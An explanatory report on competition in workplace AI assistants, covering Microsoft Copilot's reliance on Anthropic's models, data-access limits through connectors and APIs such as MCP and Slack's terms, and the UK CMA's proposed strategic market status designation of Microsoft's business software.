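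On one view, Microsoft has made AI models replaceable, as its move back towards OpenAI's models suggests. *Microsoft trains sales staff to steer customers away from OpenAI, Anthropic* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company also trains its sales staff to present Copilot and its own models ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. A worker using auto mode may never know that Claude wrote a forecast, so a good forecast does little for Anthropic's reputation.

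The opposite view is that Microsoft is helping a competitor to grow. Anthropic earns money from organisations that might never have signed a contract with it, and might learn which office tasks businesses value and where its models fail. Suppose it keeps $6 on a seat sold through Microsoft and $12 on one it sells itself. Supplying Microsoft then earns Anthropic more money as long as it would have sold fewer than half of those seats directly. Anthropic can use these earnings to improve its own office products.

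There is little public evidence of how much Anthropic has learned from Copilot. Claude Cowork came out before Copilot Cowork, so in that case Microsoft learned from Anthropic, its supplier. Anthropic also built most of its direct business on coding, where it didn't need Microsoft to reach customers.

So far, Anthropic seems to be having trouble competing inside Microsoft's own programs. In November 2026, Anthropic's latest business products worried Microsoft's investors, but Microsoft's internal data showed that use of Claude's features in Office was stalling, according to Holmes in *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*. The data come from Anthropic's competitor and exclude the spreadsheets and documents that people create in Claude's own app.

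Microsoft's payments to Anthropic may be better evidence of how much Copilot needs Claude than either company's claims. If the payments fall as OpenAI's and Microsoft's own models improve, Claude was a temporary fix for Copilot. If they keep rising even though Microsoft can run OpenAI's models without a fee, Copilot must still need Claude for tasks that the cheaper models can't do.

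## Access to workplace data and the British case on Microsoft

Anthropic and OpenAI can sell an assistant to a company without Microsoft's help, but the assistant still needs access to the company's emails, messages and files. Other software companies hold most of this data, decide how outsiders may read it, and increasingly sell their own assistants. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is considering whether to set rules for Microsoft, the largest of them.

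### How a connector works

An outside assistant reads a company's data through a connector, which has to respect each worker's permissions. Before a worker can use the connector, an administrator approves it and the worker signs in. For email, the mail program then issues a token, a digital key that lets the assistant read what the worker can read. When the worker asks a question, the assistant sends a search request with the token, the mail program returns the matching emails, and the model reads them before it answers. The assistant sends these requests through the mail program's application programming interface (API), which defines the requests the program accepts from other software.

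Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard, in November 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to write a new connector for every combination of assistant and program. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server for a product such as a calendar. The server gives any assistant a list of actions, such as finding a free hour or creating a meeting, and describes the information each one needs. The model picks an action and fills in the details, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

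MCP standardises the format of these requests, but the company that provides the calendar still decides which ones to accept. A server might let an assistant search a mailbox but not send a reply, or return only ten emails at a time. A company can therefore support MCP and still give outside assistants much less access than its own.

### Slack's new terms

Slack, which Salesforce owns, changed its API terms in May 2025. Outside companies could no longer use the API to copy customers' messages in bulk, keep long-term copies or indexes of them, or train language models on them. The change affected Glean, which sells a search engine and assistant that work across a company's programs. According to press reports that June, Glean told customers that the new terms would make it harder to use their own data with their chosen AI product.

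Glean copies messages in advance and builds an index of them, so it can rank a Slack message against an email or a document. If it has to send each question to Slack instead, it can use only the messages that Slack's search returns.

Slack also limited how quickly some apps could read conversations. A new commercial app from outside Slack's official marketplace could make one request a minute for up to 15 messages, so reading a million messages would take about 46 days. An app that a customer had built for its own use could still make 50 requests a minute for up to 1,000 messages each, enough to read a million in 20 minutes.

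Salesforce said it was protecting customers' data. Stored copies do carry risks, because a copy in another company's index may not update straight away when someone deletes a message or leaves a private channel, and every copy gives attackers another target. But live connections carry risks too. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from a sales chatbot called Drift and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. A ban on stored copies would not have prevented this. Salesforce also had a commercial reason to restrict Glean, because it sells its own AI search in Slack.

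In October 2025, Slack announced an MCP server and a new search API for approved outside products, including ChatGPT and Claude. These products can search a user's messages when the user asks a question, but can't keep copies of what they find. This access is enough for an assistant that answers one question at a time, but it doesn't replace Glean's index.

### Quotas, fees and licences

Other software companies have limited or charged for access. Atlassian, whose programs hold many companies' task lists and internal documents, announced hourly quotas for outside apps, starting in March 2026. Celonis, which analyses how companies carry out routine work such as paying invoices, sued the German software company SAP in 2025. Celonis alleged that SAP's fees made it too expensive for customers to share their own data with outsiders.

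In June 2026, according to *Anonymous Provider of AI Services*, Microsoft required a customer to have a Copilot licence before an outside agent could use MCP to reach Work IQ, its service that finds relevant emails, meetings and documents. Outsiders could use Microsoft's ordinary API without that licence, but the provider said the API didn't match Copilot's access to Teams meetings, protected files or the document a worker has open.

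Suppose an outside assistant costs $25 per worker a month, and a firm values it at $35 with ordinary access and $50 with Work IQ. The firm gains $10 by buying it with ordinary access. To get Work IQ, it would also have to pay $30 for Copilot, bringing the total to $55, which is more than the $50 the assistant would be worth. If the firm wants Copilot anyway, the outside assistant has to add at least $25 of value to what Copilot provides. An outside seller therefore has to compete with less data or find customers who will pay for two assistants.

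Microsoft told the CMA that outside companies can use "the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses". It also pointed to its support for MCP in GitHub, Windows 11 and its tools for building agents. The CMA could test the competing claims by giving Copilot and an outside assistant the same user's permissions, asking both the same questions, and checking which emails, meetings and files each could reach.

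The unnamed seller wants the CMA to make Microsoft build Copilot using only APIs that are open to everyone. If Microsoft's description of its APIs is accurate, this rule should burden it little. But it could delay new features, because a company has to document and support a public API for years, whereas it can change a private one at any time.

### The legal tests for designation

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity without finding that the company did anything wrong. The activity must have a link to Britain, and the company must have annual turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. Microsoft easily meets the turnover requirement.

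The company must also have "substantial and entrenched market power" and "a position of strategic significance". To judge the first, the CMA has to look at least five years ahead. The second requires only one of four conditions:

- The company is very large in the activity.
- Many other businesses depend on its products.
- It could extend its power into other activities.
- It can strongly influence how other companies behave.

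The CMA estimates that more than 20 million people in Britain rely on Microsoft's business software for their daily work, out of about 34 million people with jobs. Microsoft therefore seems likely to meet at least one of the four conditions. It is harder to judge whether Microsoft's power will last, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before the CMA's proposed decision.

### Five products grouped together

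The investigation covers five kinds of software. The CMA published these British figures when the investigation began, as ranges to protect Microsoft's confidential data. They cover Microsoft's 2025 financial year, except the server figure, which is for 2024.

| Software | Microsoft's main products | CMA figure for Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Office suite | Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams | 20–30 million users in organisations |
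| PC operating system | Windows 11 | 15–25 million users of packages that include it |
| Server operating system | Windows Server | 30–40% of operating system use on Microsoft's cloud |
| Database software | SQL Server | $0.5–1 billion in revenue from packages that include it |
| Security software | Entra ID, Intune, Defender | 20–30 million users and $1–1.5 billion in revenue |

The law allows the CMA to assess several activities as one if they have similar purposes or work together for a specific purpose. For Microsoft's five products, the CMA suggests the purpose of providing a software environment in which organisations can work effectively, securely and at scale. Microsoft objects that the products have different customers and competitors. The suggested purpose is broad enough to cover almost anything that runs on an office computer. A stronger argument for grouping the products is that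 customers often buy them in one contract and that the products depend on one another, as some English councils' purchasing records show.

How the products are grouped matters because Microsoft's position varies so much between them. The seller cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77 per cent of the market for online office software sold to large organisations. Microsoft looks much weaker in server operating systems. It says that even on its own cloud, more than two-thirds of customers' processing capacity runs on Linux, a free alternative to Windows Server.

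The CMA treats Copilot as part of the office suite, whether people use it inside Word or in its own app. The seller wants the CMA to include any Microsoft AI that performs the suite's functions or reads its data, even if it has no visible interface. Otherwise, an agent that prepared reports in the background might not be covered by rules written for visible features in Word. The seller also asked the CMA to add GitHub, partly because in April 2026 Microsoft began training its models on GitHub Copilot users' code and requests. That change applies only to users on the free, Pro and Pro+ plans, who can opt out.

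### What the CMA might regulate

The CMA is worried that customers won't consider a rival when Microsoft's package already includes something similar. It is exploring whether customers should be able to leave out a Microsoft product without a commercial penalty, including when Microsoft adds a new AI tool to an existing package. The European commitments on Teams are a partial model, but the CMA can't enforce them in Britain.

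On interoperability, the CMA is examining unequal access to APIs and whether Microsoft can combine data across its products in ways that competitors can't. It accepts that close integration can make software faster and more secure.

The CMA's concern about defaults includes where Microsoft puts its buttons, which features it switches on in advance and how many steps it takes to use a rival's product. The CMA notes that AI features which learn from a customer's use become more valuable over time. An assistant that a company gets by default could therefore be harder to replace in its third year of use than in its first, even if a rival's assistant was equally good at the start.

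If the CMA designates Microsoft, it can impose "conduct requirements" on these subjects after a public consultation. It can act to prevent future harm, without having to prove that Microsoft has already harmed competition. For a broader "pro-competition intervention", it would need to carry out another investigation and find an adverse effect on competition.

The CMA may also decide not to act if a company offers voluntary changes that would work sooner. The seller warns against relying on such promises. Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would show Windows users a choice of browsers but failed to do so for a long period, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013.

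### The proposed decision and its roadmap

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft across all five products. Salvador (2026) reported in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that more than a million British businesses and public bodies use them.

The CMA found that Microsoft had a "strong position" in each of the five, according to *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026). The CMA attributed this to the barriers customers face to switching. Woollacott reported that these include Microsoft's commercial practices and the advantages of using products that work closely together.

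To learn more about these barriers, the CMA had hired Jigsaw Research to ask customers how they buy software, what alternatives they have and whether they could switch, according to the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). This kind of research can explain why customers stay with Microsoft, but it is less useful for estimating how many would leave if switching were easier, because it relies on detailed answers from a small number of customers.

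The CMA published a roadmap with the proposal, setting out possible next steps on cloud licensing, interoperability, AI features in office software, communication tools and security software, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). On AI, the CMA plans to investigate whether customers can choose freely and whether Copilot's competitors have a "level playing field". It has not yet concluded that Copilot has an unfair advantage. The proposal is provisional until the final decision, which is due by 13 February 2027.

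### Whether AI weakens Microsoft's position

In March 2026 the CMA thought the market for workplace AI was open but could close if outside products didn't work well with Microsoft's, Computer Weekly reported. The unnamed seller expects AI to strengthen Microsoft, arguing that AI tools need access to a customer's work, much of which is in Microsoft 365, so whoever controls that access controls which tools succeed.

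The seller compares this with Teams, quoting the European Commission's view, in its decision accepting Microsoft's commitments, that "most customers tend to centralise on one product over time". If so, using two products side by side would protect rivals only temporarily. AI assistants don't clearly fit this pattern, since about half of the American businesses buying AI in Ramp's index paid both OpenAI and Anthropic.

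Microsoft argues that AI makes its market position less secure, because small teams can now build software that once took a large company to build. It also pointed the CMA to the huge number of people who use ChatGPT and Gemini, but most of them are consumers. In February 2026, ChatGPT had about 100 times as many weekly users as paying business users.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses is better evidence for Microsoft's argument, but much of it comes from coding, and Microsoft's suite has kept adding seats. AI might even strengthen the suite's position. As assistants become more useful, customers may place more value on keeping their email and files on a system that assistants can read, and for many customers that system is Microsoft 365.

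### What companies and think tanks told the CMA

*Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reports that 25 organisations supported designation when the CMA asked for comments on the investigation's scope. Many of the respondents compete with Microsoft or want better terms from it. One rival, in *Anonymous provider of enterprise software*, complained of "deliberately unmatchable technical integration" and supported examining the agents in Microsoft's suites.

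On 2 December 2026, the CMA published responses to the proposed decision, at least eight of them anonymous. Google supported designation but focused on cloud licensing, EconoTimes reported. Google argued that Microsoft's terms for running its software on rival clouds could raise prices and reduce choice. The Open Cloud Coalition, whose members include Google, cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that these practices cost the British public sector about £60 million a year. The estimate concerns cloud services and does not measure whether Copilot's rivals have fair access to data.

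Microsoft replied that customers choose its products for their value and can use alternatives alongside them. It called the proposed scope too broad and argued that commercial success doesn't prove entrenched market power. The last point is reasonable, since a company can have a large share because it makes the best product. The CMA would need to show that customers who prefer an alternative can't easily move to it.

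The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that has received funding from technology companies including Microsoft, had objected in June. Its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) argues that any market power Microsoft has in AI assistants is "clearly not substantial", because Copilot competes with Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and others. It also warns that regulation could discourage practices that help customers or do no harm.

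Copilot's modest share of the suite's users supports ITIF's first point. But the CMA is assessing Copilot as part of the suite, and one of its concerns is that Microsoft could use its strong position in office software to gain one in AI. That remains possible despite the small share, which suggests only that any such advantage had not yet been enough to win most customers. The CMA therefore has more time to gather evidence before it makes rules about AI.

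### The American inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad antitrust inquiry into Microsoft in late 2024. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the agency had sent legal demands for information to several of Microsoft's competitors. The demands covered Microsoft's licensing terms for rival clouds and how it combines AI, security and identity software with Windows and Office. The FTC had not accused Microsoft of breaking the law at that point.

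Unlike the CMA, the FTC can't designate a company and then write rules for it. Unless Microsoft agreed to a settlement, the agency would have to prove a violation, as the Justice Department did in the browser case. Bundling might be easier to challenge than limits on data access, because American courts rarely require a company to help its competitors, as Novell found in its case over WordPerfect.
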